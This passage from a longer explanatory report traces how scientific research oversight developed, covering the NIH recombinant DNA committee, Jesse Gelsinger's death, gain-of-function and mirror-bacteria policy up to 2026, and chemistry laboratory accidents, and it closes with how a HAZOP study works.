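NIH proposed the first relaxation in 1977, before Rowe and Martin had results from their polyoma tests, so the tests cannot have been the original reason for it. They did make later relaxations easier to defend.

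### The dispute over scientists regulating themselves

Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar who served on the advisory committee, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had won control of the issue by defining it narrowly. They asked how to stop organisms escaping from a laboratory, but left aside biological weapons, the genetic alteration of people and the question of who should decide. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition between laboratories, and later commercial interest, did much to drive the relaxation of the rules, and that officials presented the evidence of safety as firmer than it was.

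NIH's own documents support much of the complaint about scope. The 1976 impact statement says the discussions had focused on safety, and it discusses deliberate misuse in only one paragraph. That paragraph does, however, record that David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, had asked the US government whether the treaty against biological weapons covered recombinant DNA, and that the government's lawyer answered that it did.

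The advisory committee's membership supports the complaint about control. Of the 14 members listed in July 1976, 13 were scientists or physicians and one was a professor of government and public policy. Curtiss and Rowe both belonged to the committee, and the new strain needed its recommendation. This gave outsiders a reason to want other people on the committee, though it does not make Curtiss's and Rowe's results wrong, and few others could have done the work. Britain reserved seats on its equivalent body for trade unions and the public interest. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments in 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that lay reviewers could handle the subject without stopping research.

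Berg replied to the critics that the organisers had left out ethics and weapons on purpose, because they had three and a half days and an urgent safety question they could act on. He argued that a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement. Defenders also point to the decades of experiments since then without any known case of the feared harm. Other critics think the scientists were too cautious. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake that wasted years of research. An encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, still describes the meeting's broader implications as controversial.

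Berg's defence of the narrow agenda is persuasive for 1975, when the scientists needed interim rules within weeks. It is weaker for the following years, when NIH had time to take up the larger questions and mostly did not. As for Watson's complaint, the work turned out to be safer than feared, but nobody could have known that in 1974.

### Jesse Gelsinger

In the 1980s the advisory committee also began reviewing trials that put genes into patients. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) required experiments in the strictest category to have approval from the local committee, review by the advisory committee and approval from NIH. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve gene-transfer trials, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal authority over them. The advisory committee could still discuss new kinds of trial in public.

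Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that had no prospect of curing him. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a disabled cold virus carrying a corrective gene into the artery that supplies the liver. A massive immune reaction followed, and he died four days later.

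The trial had been through every layer of review. When the advisory committee discussed it in 1995, members worried about infusing the virus directly into the liver, and the researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere. The FDA later had them return to the liver, and nobody told the committee. FDA investigators found that Gelsinger's ammonia level just before treatment exceeded the trial's limit. They also found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after receiving a related treatment. The university later settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing.

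Reporting had failed well beyond Pennsylvania. When NIH asked for overdue reports from trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them as promptly as the guidelines required. Some of these events may have had nothing to do with the treatment, but a committee that does not hear about harm cannot revise its judgement of the risk. As in Birmingham, the reviewers had approved a plan and then did not know how the work was going.

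NIH tightened the procedure afterwards. Its revised guidelines (NIH, 2002) required the advisory committee to complete its review of a gene-transfer trial before the first participant enrolled. This requirement did not give the committee a way to monitor a trial once it had begun.

### The committee's end and the new rules

As gene therapy became more familiar, the extra layer of review looked redundant. In 2019, NIH ended the advisory committee's review of individual trials and had the committee advise on new biotechnologies in general instead. Institutional biosafety committees kept their role. NIH has also kept adding rules before accidents happen. NIH (2024) set minimum containment for laboratory work on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

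A larger reform began when NIH (2025) announced on 9 September that it would modernise its oversight of biosafety. Besides widening the guidelines' scope, the draft policy of August 2026 sorts research by risk into three tiers:

- Work with a new or emerging microbe that has no established containment level would need approval from NIH as well as the local committee. So would a first request to lower the containment for a dangerous one.
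- Most work with dangerous or genetically modified organisms would need the local committee's approval.
- For lower-risk work, one member or a small group could approve on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines do not permit.

The draft rules would loosen some controls. They would no longer cover genetically modified plants, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). Their list of work that needs NIH's own approval also omits the transfer of drug resistance to microbes, which now needs the director's approval. A separate federal policy on the riskiest research may cover some of those experiments.

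Several provisions address the weakness that Gelsinger's death exposed. Approvals would expire after three years at most, and researchers would need a new review before any change that might affect safety. Institutions would have to notify NIH within 24 hours of a suspected laboratory infection or any incident in the two highest grades of laboratory, and publish all their incident reports. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses, and NIH could not use them to punish an institution unless the incident had infected someone or released something into the environment. If institutions use the centre, it could begin to fill the gap in the accident record that frustrated Pike in the 1970s.

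The penalty for violating the policy would still be loss of funding. The policy would cover all biomedical research at any institution that takes NIH money, including projects that others fund. A private laboratory that takes no NIH money could still ignore it.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some of these molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting medicines. But immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence. The viruses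 that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it.

CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists were behind the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells, much as Berg had planned the experiment that started the debate over recombinant DNA. The scientists at Asilomar thought containment was good enough for most work to continue, but the 2024 group argued that even a disabled mirror bacterium would be too risky, because containment could fail and someone else could build a hardier version. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

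The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Deciding where to stop is harder, because the chemistry behind mirror medicines could also bring a mirror cell closer. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions on such research.

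NIH's draft policy would probably require NIH approval for work on a mirror bacterium, because it would be a novel organism with no established containment level. Under the draft, NIH would decide what containment the work needs, whereas the 2024 group says that nobody should do it. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical as of November 2026, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, described a possible way to detect one.

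## Review of experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Virologists have made bird flu viruses that pass between mammals more easily than their natural ancestors do. This work is part of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability. Most of this research is low-risk, but some is disputed. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Michael Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the disputed work. The US government still issued rules for it in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, and twice stopped paying for some experiments while it worked out the next version.

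The danger of these experiments depends on how likely a virus is to escape and how far it would then spread. SARS provided evidence about escapes several years before the debate over altered flu viruses began.

### SARS escapes in three cities

The SARS epidemic killed nearly 800 people before WHO declared it contained in July 2003. Within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in three cities. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes: one in Singapore, one in Taipei and four in Beijing.

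The Singapore patient was a graduate student who worked on West Nile virus. Investigators concluded that the SARS virus had contaminated his samples. In Taipei, a military scientist at a laboratory with the highest biosafety level probably caught the virus while cleaning up spilled waste, and he flew to a conference before he fell ill. Neither man infected anyone else.

The outbreak in Beijing was worse. Staff at the national virology institute believed they had killed the SARS virus they were working with, so they took it out of high containment and used it in an ordinary laboratory. One infected student travelled home by train to Anhui province, where her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. A nurse who had treated the student in Beijing also fell ill and passed the virus on. A table in *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired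 Infections* gives eight cases for the Chinese outbreak.

According to the 2006 article *The Scientific Response to a Pandemic*, these laboratories had the best equipment but lacked training and experience with dangerous microbes. Consistent with this, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a survey of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69% of which involved mistakes in following procedures.

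In November 2004, China issued national regulations for laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes, and in 2005 Singapore passed a law on dangerous agents. Both dealt mainly with how laboratories should hold and handle microbes already known to be dangerous. American scientists had recently written about the separate problem of deliberately making a microbe more dangerous.

### The ferret experiments

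In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including making a microbe more transmissible and changing which species it could infect. The committee wanted experts to review such experiments before they began. The government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, but did not require anyone to send it proposals.

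Seven years later, two teams announced that they had done such an experiment. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. NIH had funded both projects.

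The advisory board saw the work only as finished manuscripts, so it could judge only who should read them. It first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. In early 2012 officials called the members to a meeting near Washington to reconsider, and leaders of the NIH, which had funded the research, argued for publishing in full. The board then voted for full publication. Imperiale, a board member, found the public health argument compelling but told Undark that he went back to the airport exhausted, wondering what would happen if something went wrong.

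Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this line of work voluntarily. They began their pause in January 2012, planning to wait 60 days, and ended up waiting about a year. They already had the altered viruses by then, whereas Berg and his colleagues had called their pause in 1974 before anyone had done the experiments they feared most.

New rules came quickly, prompted by the news that somebody had done the experiment rather than by an accident. The news came seven years after the Fink committee's warning. In March 2012 the government told its funding agencies to check their projects on 15 microbes and toxins for seven kinds of worrying result. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents, from February 2013, a month after the voluntary pause ended. One set up an extra funding review for experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. The other proposed duties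 for universities, and the government made these final in September 2014.

### Three near misses and a funding pause

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories disclosed three incidents within about a month:

- CDC staff in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, did not wait long enough to confirm that they were dead, and passed the samples to laboratories with lighter precautions. CDC's first estimate was that about 75 employees might have come into contact with live bacteria.
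- On 1 July, workers clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow.
- A CDC laboratory had sent the Department of Agriculture a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The recipients noticed in May, after their chickens died, but CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July.

Nobody fell ill, so all three were near misses. The anthrax incident repeated the mistake made in Beijing ten years earlier, when staff also assumed a microbe was dead and moved it somewhere less secure. In 2015 an army laboratory in Utah found it had been making the same mistake for years and had posted live anthrax to laboratories across the country.

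On 17 October 2014 the White House suspended new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus. It cited the three incidents, although none of them involved making a microbe more dangerous. Critics had been arguing for some time that if the country's leading laboratories could lose track of smallpox and ship the wrong flu virus, nobody should assume that they would contain a virus designed to spread. About twenty of these critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, happened to meet in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July. Some wanted a moratorium, but the statement they agreed on called only for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds also signed a rival statement that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

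So the incidents led to a rule, but it addressed a different hazard from the one they had exposed. The rule also stopped more research than intended. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. Undark spoke to virologists whose studies of ordinary seasonal flu had also stopped, in one case probably because grant reviewers had misunderstood the proposal.

### The committee nobody could see

The pause lasted three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, lifted it and introduced a review framework known as P3CO. An experiment qualified for review if officials could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". That meant a microbe that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to make them severely ill, and that someone had made better at spreading or causing disease.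 Surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt.

A proposal first had to pass NIH's scientific review. If NIH staff then thought it met the definition, they referred it to a committee in the department, which weighed the risks against the benefits and advised NIH whether to fund the work. The department did not disclose who was on the committee.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. The number may be low because few researchers proposed such dangerous work, which would fit Imperiale's estimate of a dozen laboratories. It may equally be low because NIH, which wanted to fund good virology, referred too few projects. Congress's audit office pointed out in 2023 that the framework did not define "reasonably anticipate". Because the committee worked in secret, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

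Research done without federal money was exempt from review. When Boston University scientists combined parts of two strains of the covid virus in 2022, the university told critics that the work was exempt for this reason, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The secrecy was hard on applicants too. A scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously had applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that helped the covid virus spread. The team planned to put the mutations, which already existed in nature, into a weakened form of the original virus. NIH's experts liked the proposal but sent it for the special review over the team's objections. The researchers had no template, so they had to guess what the committee wanted. They submitted their documents in January 2024, after more than a year of exchanges with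 officials. The committee turned them down in July, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so much time. Imperiale, who looked at a description of the case, could not say whether the work was dangerous but thought the delay was unacceptable.

### From covid to a ban

The advisory board began discussing reforms to the framework in January 2020, then put them aside so that members could work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). It delivered its proposals three years later. By then covid had changed the debate, as many experts accepted that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, where researchers had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses. Others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals, and the question remains open.

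Covid also exposed a weakness in the 2017 definition. The disease killed a small fraction of the people it infected, so a virus like it might not have counted as severe enough to need review. The policy that the Biden administration issued in May 2024 lowered the threshold to moderate or severe disease and divided research into two categories. Universities and funders would review research in both, and a government department would also review research in the higher category. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy to the pandemic and to worries about the Wuhan studies, but notes that it was narrower than a draft that had alarmed scientists. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the final policy an A minus and regretted how little the government would tell the public about the projects it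 approved.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and promised a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH (2025) gave researchers until 30 June to search their own portfolios for such work. Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy. The replacement was dated 20 July 2026, by which time American virologists had spent more than fourteen months under a suspension whose exact limits nobody had defined.

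The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The seven are:

1. making a microbe or toxin more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
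3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it hardier or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating one that has died out or been eradicated

If an experiment only might have one of these results, the researcher and a university panel of at least five experts must assess its risks and benefits. The proposal then goes to the single national board that will replace the reviews by separate departments. The board advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days, and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared that the rules did not apply. This improves on the 2017 framework, which had no routine check on work that nobody referred for review.

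Under the policy, a researcher whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise or report this can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy bans purely computational work, including the design of new microbes, only if it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

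The government was supposed to set up the national board by 18 October 2026 and issue detailed guidance by 17 November. Under the U.S. Government policy, the suspension lasts until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system is in place. NIH still had the flagged projects on hold in September. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, and according to the policy, closing this gap would require a new law.

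### Licensing the microbe instead of the experiment

One set of American rules, the Federal Select Agent Program, does bind private laboratories. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which grew out of the 1996 law on transfers of dangerous agents and the stricter laws that followed the anthrax attacks. Possessing a listed microbe or toxin without registering is a crime. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, inspectors visit, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release.

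The programme reflects these origins in terrorism, as it is mainly about who holds a microbe and whether they can keep it locked up. It requires prior approval for only a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The CDC laboratory that mishandled anthrax in 2014 was registered and its staff had passed their checks, but neither safeguard could reveal that the method for killing the bacteria did not work.

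Whether a laboratory needs a licence also depends on a list. This makes the requirement fairly clear, but an unlisted virus, such as seasonal flu, needs no licence even if an experiment could make it more dangerous. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the July policy, by contrast, replaced a limited list with a judgement about consequences. This covers microbes that a list would miss, but every virologist has to guess how a reviewer will see the consequences.

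Even with a list, people can be confused about which viruses it covers. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, a virologist then at the University of Pittsburgh, received bird flu viruses that had been weakened for safety. The university's biosafety officers believed they were select agents and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. Lakdawala says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed proper procedures.

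### How large is the risk?

In 2014, Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated the danger from a record of about two infections per thousand laboratory-years in American high-containment laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years, would have a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ (about 18%) chance of at least one infection. If one infection in ten led to wide spread, in line with the modelling they cited, that decade of research would carry roughly a 2% chance of starting a pandemic.

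Fouchier answered in 2015 that a pandemic from this work should happen less than once in 33 billion years. He got this figure by multiplying the small chances that each of his own laboratory's safeguards would fail. These included extra barriers, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people.

Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may exaggerate the danger in an unusually careful one, but his multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. In Birmingham in 1978, supervision, cabinet work and vaccination policy had all lapsed in the same department at once. A number as small as Fouchier's mostly reflects confidence that nothing like that will happen. Judging by the accident reports, Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate looks more accurate, though it rests on a handful of infections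 and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

There is also a precedent for a worldwide outbreak. In 1977, a strain of H1N1 flu reappeared after a two-decade absence. It closely resembled viruses from around 1950, though natural flu viruses usually change over 27 years. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute the strain's return to an accidental release, perhaps from work on a vaccine.

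The benefits are just as hard to estimate. Kawaoka has argued that the ferret studies showed countries why they should stockpile bird flu vaccine, and that safer methods could not have replaced the studies. Lipsitch doubts that laboratory findings hold in nature. Virologists once put a drug-resistance mutation into a common flu strain and found that it severely weakened the virus. The strain kept evolving outside the laboratory, and the same mutation later helped a resistant form spread worldwide. Anyone who had relied on the laboratory result would have been wrongly reassured. This example weakens the claim that such experiments can predict the next pandemic. It does not refute the virologist Vincent Racaniello's argument that nobody can know in advance where the next useful result will come from, but that argument would justify funding any experiment, however dangerous.

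The complaint about vague rules is stronger, and people on both sides share it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control for more than a decade, as saying the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, the ban on changing which species a microbe infects could cover the routine practice of adapting human viruses to mice to test drugs. Whether it does depends on whether serious harm to society "could" follow. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any medical benefits, even though the research is supposed to be forbidden.

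Vague wording has already done harm. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and that some of the others studied antibodies. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Better training would have helped in Beijing and Atlanta, but it would do less about experiments that are dangerous when they succeed, since a less careful laboratory can copy the result.

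Nobody has measured how much useful research the rules have prevented, and studies that were never done are even harder to count than accidents that were avoided. Lakdawala says she and others now avoid experiments that might matter for public health because they do not want to need a lawyer. A narrower definition with worked examples, and a board that explained its decisions, would remove some of that fear without letting the most dangerous experiments through.

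## Chemistry laboratories: deaths, and the rule on prior approval

American chemistry laboratories had a rule on prior approval, set by the federal laboratory standard of 1990, before their best-known accidents. A chemist at Dartmouth College died in 1997, a research associate in Los Angeles died in 2009, and a student in Texas lost three fingers in 2010. The rule failed to prevent each accident for a different reason.

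### What the standard requires

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, did not write the standard in response to an accident. In the early 1970s it began limiting exposure to toxic substances in factories, where workers handle large amounts of a few chemicals in a repetitive process. Laboratory staff use small amounts of many chemicals and often change what they do. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2025) justifies a separate rule by these differences and by the agency's view that laboratory workers are well trained and generally have little exposure. The American Chemical Society (ACS), the chemists' professional body, had helped persuade OSHA that laboratories needed different treatment.

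OSHA proposed the standard in 1986 and issued it in January 1990. *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990) gave employers until 31 January 1991 to write a chemical hygiene plan and start following it. The plan must cover safe procedures, protective equipment, training and medical care, and it must name a chemical hygiene officer. It must also set out the circumstances in which an operation needs prior approval "from the employer or the employer's designee".

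That clause leaves nearly everything to the employer. OSHA does not name any operations that need approval, list what the approver should examine, or require a record of the decision. The designee could be the professor who wants the experiment done. Employers need a committee only "if appropriate". The clause therefore requires employers to write their own rules, and hazard review happens only if the employer's plan calls for it.

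The standard also has a gap for explosives, because it defines a hazardous chemical by its effects on health, such as poisoning or cancer. The original text also defined explosives and flammable liquids, but its only requirement for such physical hazards was to train staff about them. OSHA has since updated the definitions, but a hazardous chemical is still one that threatens health or can suffocate people.

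Some laboratories are outside the standard because federal OSHA has no authority over state and local governments as employers, including public universities. About half the states, including California but not Texas, run their own safety programmes, which do cover public employees.

### Karen Wetterhahn's gloves

In August 1996, Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth who studied toxic metals, spilled a little dimethylmercury on her glove while transferring it under a ventilated hood. She needed the liquid to calibrate an instrument. About five months later she began to lose her balance and slur her speech. Her blood contained roughly 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre, when a normal level is below ten. She fell into a coma and died on 8 June 1997, aged 48.

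Chemists had known since the 1860s that dimethylmercury could kill, because it had poisoned two laboratory assistants in London, but they did not know how quickly it passes through gloves. Wetterhahn wore disposable latex gloves, and Conner writes in an Indiana University blog post that people at the time believed Wetterhahn's equipment was appropriate. After the accident, an independent laboratory found that dimethylmercury gets through latex in 15 seconds or less. OSHA reported that PVC and neoprene were no better. It advised chemists to use a less toxic substitute where they could, and otherwise to wear a special laminated glove under a heavy outer one.

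In this case, the check missed the hazard. The standard was in force and clearly covered dimethylmercury, and Wetterhahn took precautions. Prior approval would probably not have saved her, because another chemist at Dartmouth would have approved the same gloves. It could have helped only if the approver had asked whether anyone had tested that type of glove against dimethylmercury.

OSHA, however, proposed to fine Dartmouth $13,500 for violations it classed as serious, meaning that the college knew or should have known of the danger. That classification is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody could have known. Under the standard, employers had to take particular care in choosing protection against extremely hazardous chemicals. If nobody had tested the gloves, relying on them was a guess, and it was reasonable to expect more than a guess with a liquid this poisonous.

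### Sheri Sangji and the missing lab coat

Sheri Sangji, 23, had worked for less than three months in Patrick Harran's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 December 2008 she was using a plastic syringe to draw up tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air. The plunger came out of the barrel, and the liquid ignited and set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

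Sangji had done the reaction once before, at about a third of the scale. For larger amounts, the supplier recommended using gas pressure to push the liquid through a double-ended needle, which avoids the need for a syringe plunger. A review of the larger experiment might have identified this recommendation. More basic precautions did not depend on a review. University inspectors had visited that autumn, found people working without lab coats and asked the laboratory to correct this, but the practice had not changed by the day of the fire.

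California's workplace regulator fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009 for failing to train Sangji, to ensure that staff wore protective clothing, and to correct the problem that the university's own inspectors had found. Harran described her as an experienced chemist, but the regulator found no record that anyone had trained her to handle the liquid.

In December 2011 Los Angeles prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies for wilfully violating safety regulations. It was probably the first such prosecution over an accident in an American university laboratory. The board settled in July 2012. It accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promised stricter rules on training and protective clothing in chemistry departments across the University of California, and endowed a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. The prosecutors then dropped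 the charges against the board.

Harran reached a separate agreement in June 2014, without pleading guilty. He had to do 800 hours of community service, pay $10,000 to a burn centre and teach chemistry to students from poor neighbourhoods. Sangji's family thought this was far too lenient. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

Sangji's death is the clearest case in which a rule existed but nobody enforced it. The regulations already required much of what UCLA promised in the settlement. The charges may have mattered more than any new rules, because professors learned from them that they could face prison for ignoring the existing ones.

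### The explosion at Texas Tech

A year after the fire at UCLA, two graduate students at Texas Tech University were making an explosive nickel compound for a project on detecting bombs, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and expected senior students to pass it on. None of the students investigators later interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought 200 or 300 milligrams was acceptable.

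The students needed a lot of material for their tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they made about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit, without asking the professors. Small amounts had not gone off when wet, and they assumed larger amounts would behave the same way. On 7 January 2010 the senior student put about half the batch into a mortar, added a solvent and broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the powder once more. It detonated, and he lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye.

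The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes what had gone wrong before that day. The Board, a small federal agency, investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot punish anyone. Johnson noted in a trade magazine article, *‘One major incident away’*, that the Board normally deals with industry.

Two near misses had happened in the same research groups about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began to bang loudly and a student fled. In the other, a student confused the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The mistake came out at a group meeting, where the professor asked how much there was and immediately divided the explosive into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this. Nobody reported the incident outside the groups or wrote down a limit.

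The university's safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professor and the head of department, but frequently nothing changed. The safety office saw itself as a consultant and had no authority to close a laboratory. It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for finance, who had no say over research. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. Others said they could not "babysit" their students.

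Texas Tech had a chemical hygiene plan modelled on the federal standard, although as a public university in Texas it had no legal duty to write one. Like the standard, the plan required prior approval for some procedures involving chemicals that damage health, but not for work with explosives. The explosion was therefore mainly a case of a missing rule rather than missing knowledge, since the professors knew that quantity mattered and the US Navy had guidelines on how much explosive could cause what injury.

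The research contracts required a committee to approve any work with human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA before it began, but they had no such requirement for explosives. So Texas Tech already had a committee to review recombinant DNA work, which had not caused the harm people feared, while two students could decide by themselves to make 10 grams of an explosive.

New rules followed within months. All the universities in the project stopped their explosives work until outside specialists could audit their procedures, which took about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. The specialists recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, which the Navy guidelines associate with injury but not permanent injury. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams. The university's biosafety committee began to review work with explosives, and the safety office moved under the vice president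 for research, who controlled internal research money.

### Industrial disasters and the laws that followed

Accidents at chemical plants have led more directly to legislation, although it often took years:

| Accident | Harm | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, England, June 1974 | An explosion killed 28 workers | British regulations of 1982 made companies notify the authorities of large stores of dangerous chemicals |
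| Seveso, Italy, July 1976 | A cloud containing dioxin gave about 200 people, mostly children, a disfiguring skin disease | A European directive of 1982 made companies identify major hazards, plan for emergencies and inform neighbours |
| Bhopal, India, December 1984 | A leak of methyl isocyanate killed 3,787 people by one official count, and over 15,000 by other estimates | India passed an environmental protection law in 1986, and a US law of the same year gave communities a right to know about nearby chemicals |

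At Flixborough, the company Nypro removed one of six linked reactors after it cracked and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Staff sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody properly calculated the forces on it. The pipe gave way after two months.

The bill that became Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act originated in a 1972 report and was already before Parliament when the Flixborough explosion happened. It became law eight weeks later. The measures that the explosion prompted came from an expert committee the government set up afterwards, and they took eight years.

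In the United States, Bhopal also contributed to a 1990 law requiring OSHA to regulate the risk of chemical disasters. An explosion in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers in October 1989, so it is hard to say how much each accident contributed. OSHA's 1992 rule applies to companies that hold more than set amounts of listed chemicals. A team must analyse what could go wrong in each process and repeat the analysis at least every five years. Companies must also review most changes before making them, which would have covered the temporary pipe at Flixborough.

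This is much closer to hazard review than the laboratory standard's clause on prior approval is. OSHA specified what the analysis must address and who must take part, and listed acceptable methods. But laboratories rarely hold enough of any chemical for the rule to apply.

### How a HAZOP works

OSHA's list of methods includes the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers at the British company ICI developed it in 1963, eleven years before Flixborough, while designing a phenol plant. They wanted a systematic way to criticise the design. The team met three days a week for four months and found many hazards that nobody had noticed.

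In a HAZOP, people who know the design, the chemistry and the daily running of the plant go through the drawings one section at a time. They first agree on what each section is meant to do. Then they combine a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as", with what flows through the section or happens in it. Each combination describes a way the plant could depart from its design. The team asks what could cause the departure, what would follow and whether existing safeguards are enough.

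Suppose a pump slowly feeds chemical B into a vessel of chemical A. The two react and produce heat, which cold water carries away through a jacket around the vessel. Part of the team's record might look like this:

| Departure | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No** cooling water | The water pump fails | The mixture overheats and the vessel may burst | Stop the feed automatically when the water stops |
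| **More** of B | A valve sticks open | The reaction makes heat faster than the water removes it | Narrow the pipe so that the flow can never exceed the cooling |
| **Less** stirring | The motor slows down | B collects at the bottom, then reacts all at once | Stop the feed when the stirrer slows |
| **Reverse** flow | Pressure in the vessel rises above the pressure in the pipe | A enters the tank where B is stored and reacts there | Fit a one-way valve and a pressure alarm |
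| Water **as well as** B | Rain leaks into the storage tank | An unplanned reaction starts | Seal the tank and test B before use |

A HAZOP can identify a hazard before it has caused an accident. The guide words prompt people to consider departures they would otherwise dismiss, such as water getting into a tank, which is how the Bhopal disaster began. The team must still recognise the consequence, however. A HAZOP of Wetterhahn's experiment could have raised the possibility of a spill on a glove, but without a permeation test the team might well have recorded the glove as an adequate safeguard.

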